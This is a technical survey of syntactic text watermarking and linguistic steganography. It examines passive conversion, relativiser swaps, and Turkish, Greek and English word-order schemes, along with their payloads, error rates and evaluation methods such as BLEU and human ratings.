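Topkara and colleagues proposed to prevent such mistakes with a more informed dictionary. Listing October as a month would help here, but names such as April can refer to a month or a person, and the dictionary would not correct the tense. Showing the changed sentences to the text's author, as the thesis suggests, is more dependable and would not take long with 80 candidates in 1,804 sentences. The author could also catch awkward results such as "this chapter, by this frank discussion, will be closed", one of two passives that the program produced from the same active sentence.

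### Why BLEU suits the task badly

The group also ran all 1,804 sentences through the parser and generator without requesting any change. They compared the output with the original sentences using BLEU, a measure designed for machine translation. BLEU calculates the proportions of single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words in a translation that also occur in a human reference translation, and takes the geometric mean of the four. It also penalises translations that are too short. A perfect match scores 1. The program's output scored 0.47.

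This score is not comparable to the 0.51 that the best system achieved in a 2005 contest for translating Arabic into English. A sentence has many good translations, and a translation's score depends on how many reference translations the evaluators supply. In one test that Topkara and colleagues cite, a human translator scored 0.35 against four references and only 0.26 against two. The Purdue program only had to return the sentence it had received, and a plain copy would have scored 1.

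Some of the lost points came from harmless changes. "Doctors said he was alive but in critical condition." came back as "he was alive but in critical condition doctors said." If the full stop counts as a word, all ten words match, along with seven of nine pairs, five of eight triples and four of seven runs of four. The score is

(10/10 × 7/9 × 5/8 × 4/7)^(1/4) = 0.726.

BLEU is almost useless for judging a change of voice. The correct passive "The allegations have been denied by the democratic party" shares no run of four words with its active original, so by the same formula it scores 0. The nonsensical "October had to hold presidential elections" also scores 0. A program would score higher by leaving the sentence unchanged.

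The group recognised that BLEU was a poor measure of meaning and used it mainly to see how well the program could process arbitrary sentences. It did reveal a weakness there, because RealPro could handle only some uses of punctuation and was not designed to turn English into English. For example, it changed "now they are just attractive" to "they are now just attractive", which is good English but was not intended. In a scheme that hides bits in the position of adjuncts, the generator could write a bit by accident. A working system should leave unmarked sentences exactly as they were and check the rest after generation.

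In a companion paper from the same year, Topkara and colleagues reported a similar score, 0.45, for 683 sentences that XTAG could parse in under 30 seconds. They then tried to improve the result by taking the dependency tree from the Charniak parser, which was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than XTAG, but the score fell to 0.24. They blamed their simple method of combining the Charniak tree with the grammatical features from XTAG. The 2007 thesis repeats the results for 1,804 sentences and adds no larger test.

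### One bit across many sentences

The new scheme describes sentences by features that are either present or absent, such as being passive, containing a word from a secret list or having an odd number of prepositions. For each bit of the message, the key determines two features. The first defines a set of sentences, and the second carries the bit. The owner changes the text until the second feature is unusually common in that set.

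The key picks a different pair of features for a 0 than for a 1. To read the bit, the owner tests both pairs and accepts the value whose pair shows the stronger deviation from ordinary text. Topkara and colleagues suggest measuring this with the chi-square statistic, which compares the observed counts O with the expected counts E:

χ² = sum of (O − E)² / E.

Suppose that the pair for a 1 consists of a secret word list and the passive voice. The text has 80 sentences with a word from the list, and in similar texts 10 per cent of such sentences are passive. The owner expects eight passives and makes 12 more. With 20 passives and 60 other sentences,

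χ² = (20 − 8)²/8 + (60 − 72)²/72 = 20.

A value this high would occur by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 texts. If the pair for a 0 gives a value of, say, 0.45, the owner reads a 1.

The bit depends on counts across many sentences, so it can survive some edits. If an editor makes six of the passives active, the value falls to 5, but the owner still reads a 1. Adding 40 ordinary sentences with words from the list, four of them passive, lowers the value from 20 to about 13. Reordering the sentences has no effect, though it could scramble the 2001 watermark. The owner can also read the text with a different parser, because a few parsing mistakes change the counts only slightly.

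Writing a bit this way takes many changes. The owner in the example made 12 passives for one bit, but the Reuters test produced only 20 grammatical passives from the whole collection. Even if the owner selected all 1,804 sentences and used all 20 passives for the same bit, χ² would be only about 2.5, again assuming that 10 per cent of the sentences were passive to begin with. The usual threshold is 3.84, which chance alone reaches one time in 20, so the program as tested could not have written a single reliable bit this way.

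The owner can get a stronger signal from the same sentences by also changing which ones are in the set. Replacing a listed word with a synonym removes an active sentence from the set, and putting a listed word into a passive sentence adds that sentence. If the owner adds 12 existing passives instead of making new ones, the set has 92 sentences, 20 of them passive, and χ² is about 14. Most of the edits are then synonym substitutions, which risk changing the meaning.

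One sentence can help carry several bits, because the selected sets may overlap. The program works on the bit with the weakest signal first. It prefers changes that damage the text little but would force an adversary to damage it a lot. It continues after every bit is readable, until it can make no further useful change within a limit on total distortion. This is meant to leave an adversary little room for further changes, but the owner may alter far more of the text than the message requires.

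Reading a bit correctly also depends on knowing what ordinary text looks like. Topkara and colleagues describe a text that often quotes Sigmund Freud, who liked double negatives such as "not insignificant". If the secret list contains words from psychology, the selected sentences will have many double negatives before anyone marks them. An unmarked text also yields a string of bits, since one of the two pairs nearly always looks stronger. To prove ownership, someone therefore has to show that the text contains a particular message and that the signal is too strong to be an accident.

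### Can an adversary undo the changes?

An adversary can turn passives back into actives with the same kind of program that made them. Topkara and colleagues replied that doing this to the whole text would take a lot of computing, change the style and cause errors in ambiguous sentences. For example, the owner might change "April had to hold a party", where April is a person, to "A party must be held by April". An adversary's program may then be unable to tell whether April is the host or the deadline. They argued that the owner avoids this problem because the original sentence was clear.

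The October sentence contradicts them, because the ambiguous phrase was already in the original and the owner's program misread it. The April example is also a problem for the owner, because readers of the marked text will probably think April is a deadline.

Otherwise, changing the voice of sentences does not look hard for an adversary or damaging to the text. In 1,804 sentences, the group's program found only 26 passives that it could try to make active. An adversary would have to convert those and the ones the owner had added, and could correct any failed conversions by hand. Fewer passives would probably not make a news report less valuable.

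The added passives are also easy to find. The program makes them from active sentences, so they are all long passives, while most ordinary passives are short. In the example with 80 sentences, an adversary without the key can remove the owner's 12 additions by making every long passive active. Most of the original eight passives remain, so the count returns to about what the owner expected in unmarked text, and the bit is lost.

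The group's second answer was that the adversary doesn't know which features carry the message. The adversary can usually change a sentence back in several ways, and only one of them restores the secret feature. This defence works better for adjuncts, because the adversary may not know whether "recently" originally stood before or after the verb. It does little to protect a change of voice. If the adversary restores the original active sentence, that also restores every feature the passive changed, including the number of prepositions, because "by" is removed.

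Topkara and colleagues accepted that some changes can be reversed in only one way and suggested combining them with others, such as synonym substitution or the removal of repeated information. In their example, John says he liked a restaurant's food but prefers his spouse's cooking, and asks Bob what he thinks. The program shortens Bob's answer from "I too prefer my spouse's cooking" to "Me too". An adversary would struggle to restore the missing words, but the short answer could also mean that Bob liked the food.

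The same idea could protect some passives. If the context makes the agent clear, the owner can shorten the marked sentence to "the allegations have been denied". It then looks like an ordinary short passive, and an adversary has to work out who denied the allegations before making it active. But the owner's program has to recognise when the context is clear enough, which is harder than the task it got wrong with October. Topkara's thesis repeats the group's replies, but its introduction concedes that almost all sentence-level changes are reversible and that this makes such watermarks vulnerable to removal.

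## Which changes readers accept

The Purdue group scored its Reuters sentences only for grammar. In *The syntax of concealment*, Murphy and Vogel (2007) of Trinity College Dublin showed their program's output to human readers. They ran a large collection of newspaper text through the prototype, which hides bits by making small, reversible changes to syntax. They report a success rate of 96 per cent and a payload of 0.3 bits per sentence, about 18 times what the Reuters test would allow.

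Both figures assume a perfect parser, which doesn't exist. Text that linguists have parsed by hand can be used instead, as in Murphy's study of 6,000 such sentences. The results therefore indicate how much English grammar permits, which is more than a working program can use.

### Small words that can come and go

The changes are much smaller than a switch from active to passive. Lin's *A Survey of Different Methods of Linguistic Transformation for Steganography* (2014), written under Vogel's supervision, describes two kinds. The program can add or drop the complementiser "that", which introduces a clause after a verb such as "said". It can also change or drop the relativiser ("that", "who" or "which") in a restrictive relative clause, which identifies the person or thing meant. Wai and Khine's *Syntax Bank and HMAC based Syntactic Steganography Approach for Information Security* lists the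 same two kinds and describes both as highly predictable and reasonably common.

These alternations have gaps of their own, as the following examples show.

| Choice | Both forms work | Only one form works |
|---|---|---|
| "That" or nothing after a verb | She said (that) the road was closed. | Who did she say called? |
| "That" or nothing in a relative clause | the letter (that) Ann wrote | the man that called |
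| "Who" or "that" | the nurse who/that called | my mother, who is ill |
| "Which" or "that" | the bridge which/that collapsed | the house in which they live |

A program that added "that" to "Who did she say called?" would produce "Who did she say that called?", which most speakers reject. Dropping "that" from "the man that called was angry" leaves "the man called was angry". A good parser can recognise these cases because they depend on sentence structure, not on what the reader already knows.

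Some relative clauses offer three forms. "The letter that Ann wrote" can also be "the letter which Ann wrote" or "the letter Ann wrote".

A parse isn't enough to choose between "who" and "which", because the program must also determine whether the noun refers to a person. Lin reports that Murphy and Vogel's program uses WordNet and COMLEX, another electronic dictionary, to calculate how human-like a noun phrase is. The threshold is 0.5, and a sender who wants more security can raise it, though this presumably leaves fewer carriers. "Nurse" and "bridge" should cause no trouble, but "cleaner" may mean a person or a liquid, and writers disagree about whether to use "who" for a committee.

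The receiver can repeat this calculation because the swap doesn't change the noun. This is an advantage over testing whether a subject is familiar to the reader.

The swaps also avoid most of the trouble with information packaging and scope, because the other words stay in place. They can change style slightly, although Lin concludes that they preserve it along with meaning. "She said the road was closed" is slightly less formal than "She said that the road was closed", and many American newspapers use "which" only for clauses set off by commas. A copy editor at one of them would routinely change "the bridge which collapsed" to "the bridge that collapsed", erasing the hidden bit.

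### Four failures in a hundred

At 0.3 bits per sentence, a 128-bit message takes 427 sentences. If the message is encrypted and each carrier has two forms, about 64 of the carriers will need changing. If 4 per cent of the changes fail, the finished text contains between two and three bad sentences on average, and the chance that it contains none is

0.96⁶⁴ = 0.07.

This calculation treats the failures as independent. At the Reuters success rate of 39 per cent, about 39 of the 64 changes would fail, and the text would be unusable. Two or three failures in 427 sentences are a smaller problem, and the sender could find them by rereading the text before sending it.

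How much these failures matter also depends on how readers judge ordinary newspaper prose, which contains clumsy and ungrammatical sentences even when unaltered. If readers object to one unchanged sentence in 50, half the apparent failures would be expected without any changes. For a secret message, the useful comparison is between the failure rates of changed and unchanged sentences.

### Moves and clefts

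The 96 per cent figure does not cover passives, clefts or moved adjuncts, because the system that Lin and Wai and Khine describe makes none of those changes. Lin comments on a sample of such changes from the Purdue group's online demonstration, which used a military manual, and finds that the sample generally preserves meaning well.

That judgement holds for a moved adjunct. One sentence in the sample becomes "In the Appendix the functions of these instruments are discussed", which is slightly stiff but means the same as the original.

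The clefts are more doubtful. "EOD teams have equipment for detection of gaseous radioactivity" becomes "It is EOD teams that have equipment for detection of gaseous radioactivity". The original means only that these teams, which dispose of explosives, have the equipment. The cleft suggests that other teams don't, and someone who needs a detector in an emergency may act on that.

Lin does object to another change in the sample. The manual gives a series of orders, among them "Attempt to save the lives of personnel" and "Prepare to initiate DECON station procedures". The program turns the second into "Initiation of DECON station procedures shall be prepared", which no longer reads as an order to anyone in particular. Lin suggests that a program could catch such cases by comparing a sentence's parse tree with those of its neighbours. This would probably work here, but the same passage opens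 with a passive ("Near shore releases should be done as a last resort action"), so a program that accepted any construction already present nearby might let the bad sentence through.

Moving the particle of a phrasal verb looks safer. "The guard switched off the alarm" and "The guard switched the alarm off" are both natural, and neither puts a new participant first. If the object is a pronoun, however, only "switched it off" is possible. A long object is better after the particle, because "switched the alarm that had kept the whole street awake off" makes the reader wait too long for "off". The program also has to distinguish particles from prepositions. "She ran up the bill" can become "She ran the bill up", but "She ran up the hill" can't become "She ran the hill up".

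A program can drop "who is" from "the woman who is waiting outside" but not from "the man who is tall", which would become "the man tall". Putting the words back is harder. In "The woman waiting outside waved", the program has to choose between "who is" and "who was" without any clue from the phrase. Adding the words can also change the meaning. "Anyone holding a ticket may enter" includes people with tickets in their pockets, but "Anyone who is holding a ticket may enter" might not. A sender could restrict the code to phrases that contain "who is" in the cover text, but the receiver couldn't then recognise the phrases from which the sender had dropped it.

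### Without the perfect parser

A real parser makes mistakes, and a program can only use a carrier that the parser has analysed correctly. Lin puts the parsers of the time at around 90 per cent accuracy per node. Suppose, for the sake of the calculation, that a program needs five correctly parsed nodes to recognise a passive. The chance that such a parser gets all five right is

0.9⁵ = 0.59,

so the program would find about 59 per cent of the passives.

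The estimate of 59 per cent is probably too low, provided that passives are no harder to parse than other sentences. It assumes that errors are independent, so that a mistake at one node doesn't affect the chance of a mistake at the next, but parsing errors tend to cluster. A parser that attaches a phrase to the wrong word often gets several nodes wrong at once, and a long, tangled sentence will contain more errors than a short one. When errors cluster, the same number of them affects fewer passives, so the program finds more. It would find 90 per cent if the five nodes were always right or wrong together, and 50 per cent if no passive ever contained more than one error.

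The calculation is sensitive to small improvements in the parser:

| Accuracy per node | Two nodes right | Five nodes right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 59% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% |
| 98% | 96% | 90% |

By the end of the 2010s, neural parsers had passed 95 per cent on the standard test, which uses text from the *Wall Street Journal*. They usually score lower on other kinds of writing, and the test doesn't measure exactly the chance that a given node is right, so the middle row is only a rough guide.

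The table also shows the advantage of changes that depend on little structure. If a parser had to get two nodes right to recognise each carrier in Murphy and Vogel's system, 90 per cent accuracy would reduce the payload from 0.3 bits per sentence to about 0.24. With five nodes, the payload would fall to about 0.18.

If the sender's and receiver's programs both miss a carrier, the only loss is capacity. The message is damaged when the parser recognises one form of a sentence but not the other. Dropping "that" makes this error more likely, because the word marks where the clause begins. In "He believed that the minister had lied", the structure is clear from the third word on. Without "that", a parser may first read "the minister" as the object of "believed", and it has to revise that analysis when it reaches "had".

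Parsing errors also lead to bad English. In "the claim that he made", the word "that" is a relativiser, and the program can replace it with "which". In "the claim that he lied", it is a complementiser, and if the parser mistakes it for a relativiser, the program produces "the claim which he lied". Readers would not accept this, so parsing errors would lower a working system's success rate as well as its payload.

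Wai and Khine use the Stanford parser, a statistical program that they acknowledge makes some mistakes. They attribute the limits of their active-passive conversion to the parser's performance, then assume that the parser is perfect. That assumption is reasonable in a study of what the grammar permits, but less so in a working system.

### Can word counts replace readers?

Checking changes automatically would be faster than asking people about each one. In *Statistically-constrained shallow text marking*, a companion paper on watermarking, Murphy and Vogel (2007) tested whether the frequency of words and phrases can predict which changes readers will accept. Their system uses shallow methods, such as labelling words as nouns, verbs or adjectives and looking for fixed patterns, instead of a full parse.

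It makes three kinds of change:

- If "who" or "which" follows a common noun, the program replaces it with "that".
- If two adjectives joined by a conjunction come before a noun, the program swaps them, so that "a cold and windy night" becomes "a windy and cold night".
- The program replaces individual nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with related words from WordNet.

In 4,000 sentences from the British National Corpus, a large collection of modern British English, the program found 53 candidates for the adjective swap and 160 for the change of relative pronoun. If each held one bit, the payload would be 0.053 bits per sentence, less than a fifth of the other system's 0.3. The difference is partly because the program ignores relative clauses that already have "that" or no relativiser.

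The method changes "who" and "which" to "that", but never the reverse. Lin explains that the researchers wanted a watermark that was hard to reverse, and restoring the original word requires deciding whether the noun is human. But their own paper on reversible changes describes a program that makes this decision, so the protection seems weak. An adversary could also hide the difference between marked and unmarked clauses without restoring anything, by changing every remaining "who" and "which" to "that".

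The program checks each candidate by comparing frequencies before and after the change. For adjectives, Lin describes two comparisons. The internal check compares the two orders of the pair, such as "cold and windy" and "windy and cold". It should reject a swap in "a black and white film", since "white and black" is much rarer. The external check looks at where the pair meets the surrounding words. If the program changed "an old and dirty coat" to "an dirty and old coat", this check should catch the mistake because "an dirty" is rare.

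Neither comparison detects a change of emphasis. "A poor but honest man" is a compliment, but reversing the adjectives ("an honest but poor man") makes it sound like a warning about his poverty.

For word substitutions, the program also checks semantic fit. It takes a window of five content words around the replacement, ignores their order and endings, and estimates how often such words occur together.

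Murphy and Vogel asked 25 judges to rate 20 sample items, half of them word substitutions, for grammatical acceptability and preservation of meaning. They then compared these ratings with the automatic scores. The correlation was strong for acceptability (r = 0.795, p = 0.001), with the automatic scores accounting for about 63% of the variation in the judges' ratings. For preservation of meaning, it was weaker and not statistically significant (r = 0.422, p = 0.356).

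The second result is less informative than it looks. With all 20 items, a correlation of 0.422 would have a p-value of about 0.06. A p-value of 0.356 is roughly what seven items would give, and with so few, the true correlation could lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.9. The test may have been too small to detect a relationship as strong as the one for acceptability. The first result also appears to rest on only about 13 items. Ten of the 20 sample items are word substitutions, so neither correlation is much evidence about the grammatical changes on their own.

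Still, there is good reason to expect frequencies to work worse for meaning than for grammar. Common phrases are usually grammatical, so counting phrases helps to find ungrammatical ones. But "The nurse closed the window" is as common and as grammatical as "The nurse opened the window". Words with opposite meanings often appear near the same words, so a program that uses only the surrounding words may choose the wrong one. Murphy and Vogel suggest that the context window may need to be wider than five content words. This could help with a word that has several senses, but would do little for "opened" and "closed".

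Automatic checks are more useful for deciding how much risk to take. A system by Wang and colleagues (2013), which Lin summarises, swaps "the" with "this", "that", "these" or "those". To replace "the", the program requires the same noun to have appeared shortly before, usually within 14 sentences. It also checks how probable the new wording is, and stricter limits leave fewer places to hide a bit. Forty readers judged the results in a novel by Mark Twain:

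| Hidden bits per kilobyte | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 6.22 | 5.67% |
| 4.76 | 1.32% |
| 1.0 | 0.3% |

Giving up a quarter of the payload removed about three quarters of the errors. Measuring the payload per kilobyte makes it look smaller than it is. If a sentence averages 100 characters, 6.22 bits per kilobyte, which Lin considers low, is about 0.6 bits per sentence, twice Murphy and Vogel's figure. At the strictest setting, one bit per kilobyte, a 128-bit message needs more than 20,000 words of cover text.

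## Reordering phrases and words in Turkish, Greek and English

English relies on word order to show who did what, so "Ann saw Bob" and "Bob saw Ann" describe different events. Turkish uses endings instead. In "Ali kitabı okudu" ("Ali read the book"), the -ı at the end of "kitabı" marks the book as the object wherever the word stands. All six orders of the three words are grammatical.

| Order | Sentence | Fixed-length code | Variable-length code |
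|---|---|---|---|
| Subject, object, verb | Ali kitabı okudu | 00 | 00 |
| Object, subject, verb | Kitabı Ali okudu | 01 | 01 |
| Subject, verb, object | Ali okudu kitabı | 10 | 100 |
| Object, verb, subject | Kitabı okudu Ali | 11 | 101 |
| Verb, subject, object | Okudu Ali kitabı | unused | 110 |
| Verb, object, subject | Okudu kitabı Ali | unused | 111 |

Since *n* usable forms can carry at most log₂ *n* bits, six equally usable orders can carry at most log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits. A fixed-length code carries only two bits, wasting almost a quarter of that capacity. With the variable-length code in the last column, the sender takes two bits and uses one of the first two orders if the next bit of the message is 0, or takes three bits and uses one of the other four if it is 1. The two cases are equally likely in a random message, so the average is 2.5 bits.

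Encoding several sentences together also helps. Twelve sentences with six possible orders each can hold 31 bits, or 2.58 per sentence, but misreading one sentence can then spoil all 31. With the variable-length code, a misread sentence can shift every bit that follows.

The six orders aren't equally usable in Turkish, so these sums overstate the capacity. Formal written Turkish normally puts the verb last, which leaves two orders, enough to hide one bit. Those two differ in emphasis, because Turkish tends to put the stressed information just before the verb. "Kitabı Ali okudu" suggests that Ali, and not somebody else, read the book, much as an English cleft would. An object without the accusative ending, such as "kitap" in "Ali kitap okudu" ("Ali read a book"), normally has to stay next to the verb.

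*Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) describes a watermark for language model output that still relies on the idea that more grammatical choice means more room for hidden bits. The watermark was tested in English, Chinese, Korean, Japanese, German and Arabic.

### Twenty rules for Turkish

Hasan Mesut Meral and colleagues at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul first looked for places in Turkish where a watermark could go. *Watermarking Tools for Turkish Texts* (Meral, Sankur and Özsoy, 2006) compared changes to word endings and sentence structure with swaps of synonyms and punctuation. The group then built a system, described in *Syntactic tools for text watermarking* (2007), and presented the work again in a journal article, *Natural language watermarking via morphosyntactic alterations* (Meral, Sankur and colleagues, 2009).

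The system first turns each sentence into a tree that shows how the phrases nest and what role each one has, such as subject. It then applies transformations that each have two forms, one for 0 and one for 1, and uses WordNet to avoid losing meaning. A secret key determines the order in which the system tries the transformations, so an adversary who knows all of them still doesn't know which one to read. The system also inserts "void" watermarks, which are apparently changes that carry none of the message.

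Kermanidis (2011), in *Capacity-rich Knowledge-poor Linguistic Steganography*, reports that the Turkish system has twenty hand-written rules, an average error rate of 12.7 per cent and a capacity of 0.5 to 1 bit per sentence. A 128-bit message therefore takes between 128 and 256 sentences. If half the bits require a change, about eight of the 64 changes will go wrong. Murphy and Vogel's English system hides less, at 0.3 bits per sentence, but has an error rate of only 4 per cent.

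This comparison is not a clean test of either language. The Turkish system uses a treebank, a collection of sentences that linguists have already parsed, while a working program would have to parse new text itself. *A Survey of Text Watermarking in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) nevertheless takes the twenty Turkish rules as a sign that languages with many suffixes suit this kind of watermark. *TextSeal* (2026) classes the scheme as an edit-based method and, like Fernandez and colleagues, gives such methods a capacity of one to two bits per sentence, more than the figure in Kermanidis's account.

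Meral's group tested its watermark by having readers edit the marked text for clarity and style wherever they thought it necessary (Chang and Clark, 2012, *The Secret's in the Word Order*). The group took fewer edits to mean that the watermark was better hidden. This is a sensible test for a watermark, since a reader who rewrites a marked phrase may also erase its bit. But as with Murphy and Vogel's failure rate, the count means little without a matching one for unchanged text.

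*Adaptive-capacity and robust natural language watermarking for agglutinative languages* (Kim and Goebel, 2011) also covers languages that build words from strings of suffixes. Kim and Goebel used dependency trees both to select sentences and to write the watermark, and found this more robust than using the surface form. This may be because a dependency tree can ignore word order. "Ali" and "kitabı" depend on "okudu" in all six versions of the sentence, so the tree can select the sentence while the order carries the bit. In the 2001 Purdue scheme, by contrast, writing a bit changed the tree used to select sentences.

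### Learning which Greek phrases can swap

Writing twenty rules by hand requires a linguist who knows the language. Kermanidis wanted a program to learn the rules for Modern Greek from ordinary text. In Greek, the words within a phrase have a fairly strict order, but the phrases can move. Her example, which means "The company gave the employees a gift each", has four phrases that can be arranged in 24 orders. She considers all 24 grammatical and identical in meaning, though she admits some such orders sound poetic or theatrical. If all 24 were equally usable, the sentence could carry 4.58 bits.

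Her program only swaps neighbouring phrases, because moving a phrase further is more likely to break a grammatical link. It uses a chunker, a shallow parser that cuts a sentence into short phrases without building a tree. The chunker needs little more than a list of 450 function words and 300 common word endings. The program then discards the words and keeps a label for each phrase:

| Kind of phrase | What the label records |
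|---|---|
| Noun phrase | case of the main noun |
| Verb phrase | active or passive, linking verb or not, any introductory conjunction |
| Prepositional phrase | the preposition |
| Adverbial phrase | relative or not |
| Conjunction | coordinating or subordinating |

The 5,244 sentences of her newspaper-based collection produced 156 labels. For every pair of labels, the program tests whether the two appear next to each other more often than expected by chance. It tests each order separately, and a pair may swap only if both orders score highly.

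Kermanidis tried four statistical measures, of which the t-test gave the fewest errors. A common form of it for neighbouring items is

*t* = (O − E) / √O,

where O is the number of times an order occurs and E is the number expected by chance. Suppose, with invented figures, that a text has 40,000 pairs of neighbouring phrases. If 15 per cent of phrases are subjects and 20 per cent are active verbs, chance predicts 40,000 × 0.15 × 0.20 = 1,200 pairs in each order. If the subject comes first 1,900 times and the verb comes first 1,450 times, the scores are 16.1 and 6.6. Both are high, so the program may learn that a subject and a verb can trade places. Kermanidis didn't set a fixed threshold. She took the 100 highest-scoring pairs and kept those that appeared in both orders.

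Noun phrases are common both before and after English verbs, so an English program without case labels might turn "The dog bit the man" into "Bit the dog the man". The Greek program can use case labels to tell a subject from an object when their forms differ. Greek neuter nouns have the same form for both, so in "Το παιδί είδε το σκυλί" ("The child saw the dog") word order still suggests who saw whom.

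Kermanidis calls the method "knowledge-poor" because it needs no grammar, parser or thesaurus, but it does need word forms to be labelled. Annotators had already done this by hand for her collection, whereas a sender with a new text would need a program to do it.

Some pairs are common in both orders across a whole text but can't swap in a particular sentence. To filter out such invalid swaps, experts first marked 5,104 possible swaps in 882 sentences as valid or invalid. Kermanidis then used these to train a support vector machine, a program that learns to separate two classes of examples. For each swap, the program used six features of each of the five phrases around the position. In tests, 82 per cent of the swaps it accepted were valid, and it found 86.2 per cent of all valid swaps.

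The final system removes the seven pairs that are more often invalid than valid and uses the shortened list everywhere, rather than having the classifier judge each new context. The receiver can reproduce this more easily, because a swap can change the surrounding phrases that the classifier would examine. But a pair that works in most sentences remains available in those where it fails.

### Several bits in one Greek sentence

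The sender and receiver share the list of swaps and a secret key. The key sets which order of each pair on the list means 0 and which means 1, and which swap positions in a sentence carry bits. With the key 1001, the sender uses the first and fourth positions and ignores the second and third.

Each swap affects only two phrases, so one sentence can hold several bits. The chosen positions must be at least two phrases apart so that one swap doesn't move a phrase needed for another. In the four-phrase sentence about the gifts, the program could use the first and last pairs if both were on its list. That would give four combinations, or two bits, which is less than half of what 24 usable orders could carry.

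The gap rule doesn't prevent a second problem, which appears in Kermanidis's worked example. One sentence has four swap positions, and the key selects the first and fourth. The first position is between an active verb and a phrase with the preposition "σε" ("to", "at" or "in"), and the second position is between that phrase and an adverb. According to her table of markings, the message requires a swap at the first position, but her explanation reverses the meaning of the marks and leaves the phrases in place.

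If the sender follows the table, the adverb ends up directly after the active verb. That pair isn't on the list, so the second position disappears. Unless the swap creates a new position elsewhere, the receiver counts three positions instead of four, and the message loses synchronisation even though nobody has altered the text.

Counting every boundary between phrases would fix this if the chunker divides the new sentence the same way. Swapping whole phrases doesn't change the number of boundaries, and the gap rule keeps each selected pair together.

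To make the hidden message harder to read, Kermanidis also suggests combining it with a key of similar length before hiding it, for example using OR. But OR would destroy information, because a key bit of 1 produces 1 whatever the message bit is. XOR would work, because the receiver can reverse it.

### What the Greek swaps are worth

Kermanidis gives capacity as the number of bits of cover text needed for each hidden bit. Converted to bits per sentence, her figures are:

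| Assumption | Payload |
|---|---|
| One bit in every sentence with a swap, before filtering | 0.91 |
| The same, after filtering | 0.88 |
| One bit at every swap position | 6.2 |

The last figure is an upper limit that her system isn't meant to reach, since she warns that so many changes would damage grammar and coherence. She reports no payload for the system with its key and gap rule. If the six positions in a typical sentence were adjacent, the gap rule would leave about three, and a key that skips half the positions would leave fewer. Her claim to beat the 0.5 to 1 bit of earlier work is therefore plausible but unmeasured. The sentences also average almost 32 words, which gives them more phrases to move.

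Two native speakers, who did not know which sentences were original, judged whether each sentence was grammatical or needed a phrase moved. The error rate with the filtered list was 13.8 per cent on the 882 sentences used for filtering and 17.2 per cent on 100 new ones. At the second rate, which is the better guide, about 11 of the 64 swaps in a 128-bit message would be faulty, and the sender would have to check the text by hand.

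Kermanidis blames many of the errors on the chunker, which sometimes splits phrases in the wrong place or attaches punctuation to the wrong phrase. A full parser would avoid some of these errors, but the method would lose the simplicity that makes it easy to adapt to another language.

The paraphrases preserved meaning better than grammar. The experts found that only 1.4 per cent differed in meaning from the originals. Halvani, Steinebach and colleagues (2013) reported that their watermark for German preserved meaning in 82.14 per cent of cases, but their method also replaced words, which is riskier than moving them. Kermanidis adds that the swaps left the style of every sentence intact, but she infers this from the small size of the changes and gives no ratings for style. Her claim is also hard to reconcile with her remark about theatrical word orders.

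### Shuffling English words

English allows fewer such moves, but some sentences still have several good orders. Chang and Clark use a program to find them without rules for particular constructions:

1. The sender's program breaks a sentence into an unordered collection of words.
2. A word-ordering program by Zhang and colleagues, which combines a model of grammar with a language model, generates the 100 best sentences it can make from them.
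3. The sender's program discards versions that leave words out and sorts the rest in an agreed way, such as alphabetically.
4. It writes the position of each version in binary. If every sentence is to carry *s* bits, the last *s* digits are the hidden bits.
5. The sender chooses a version with the required bits.

The receiver breaks up the sentence that arrives, generates the same list and looks up its position. Chang and Clark illustrate the code with six orders of a sentence about asbestos:

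| Position | Version | One bit | Two bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In our products now there is no asbestos. | 1 | 01 |
| 2 | No asbestos there is now in our products. | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | Now in our products there is no asbestos. | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | There is no asbestos in our products now. | 0 | 00 |
| 5 | There no asbestos in our products is now. | 1 | 01 |
| 6 | There now is no asbestos in our products. | 0 | 10 |

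Six versions can't support three-bit codes, because 000 and 111 would have no sentence. With two-bit codes, the sender has a choice for 01 and will prefer version 1 to the garbled version 5, but both versions for 10 are awkward. The theoretical capacity of the list is 2.58 bits, but a careful sender can rely on only one bit.

The receiver doesn't need to know which versions sound natural, since the bits depend on the whole list. The sender can therefore use any test of quality, including one that compares a new version with the original.

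To find out how often English offers a good alternative word order, Chang and Clark took 765 sentences of 8 to 25 words and punctuation marks from a standard collection of parsed text. They generated 100 orders for each sentence and kept the five that best preserved the original's grammatical relations. Thirty-four native speakers rated these on a four-point scale, and only orders with the top rating, "perfectly natural", counted as usable. "So far Manville, as a price-conscious shopper, hasn't bought much" was one that passed.

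Of the 3,825 orders, 478 passed, and these came from 321 sentences, or 42 per cent of the total. Chang and Clark call this an upper bound on the share of sentences that can carry hidden information, but people judged only five of the 100 orders for each sentence, and some of the other 95 may also have been good. Kermanidis's program found at least one swap in 91 per cent of her Greek sentences. The gap between English and Greek is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because her count includes swaps that readers would reject.

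A reordered sentence can also sound natural but have the wrong meaning, as when "Ann saw Bob" becomes "Bob saw Ann". Choosing the five closest orders makes such reversals less likely, but the judges rated the sentences without comparing them with the original. Chang and Clark also do not examine whether the changed sentences fit together as a text.

### How strict should the classifier be?

Chang and Clark trained a classifier on ratings from 34 people so that a sender can check new sentences without human judges. The classifier estimates the probability that a new order is natural, based on how far the words have moved and which grammatical relations have changed. The sender sets the minimum probability for accepting an order, which is about 90% at Chang and Clark's main setting.

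Precision is the share of accepted orders that are natural, and recall is the share of natural orders that the program accepts. *Transformations for linguistic steganography*, a thesis that includes the word-order method, treats precision as the level of security and recall as the capacity. The counts below are calculated from Chang and Clark's percentages.

| Method and data | Accepted | Natural | Precision | Recall |
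|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, development set | 10 | 9 | 90% | 17.3% |
| Classifier, development set, stricter | 7 | 7 | 100% | 13.5% |
| Classifier, test set | 15 | 14 | 93.3% | 15.6% |
| Phrase frequencies, test set | 14 | 4 | 28.6% | 4.4% |

The classifier is clearly better than the baseline, which compares how often short sequences of words occur on the web. Counting phrases works poorly when a whole sentence changes, since most of its longer sequences are too rare to appear in the data. But the classifier's precision of 93.3 per cent comes from only 15 accepted sentences, one of which was bad, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 68 to almost 100 per cent. Two judges also disagreed about 47 of the 425 orders they both rated, so the human standard is uncertain too.

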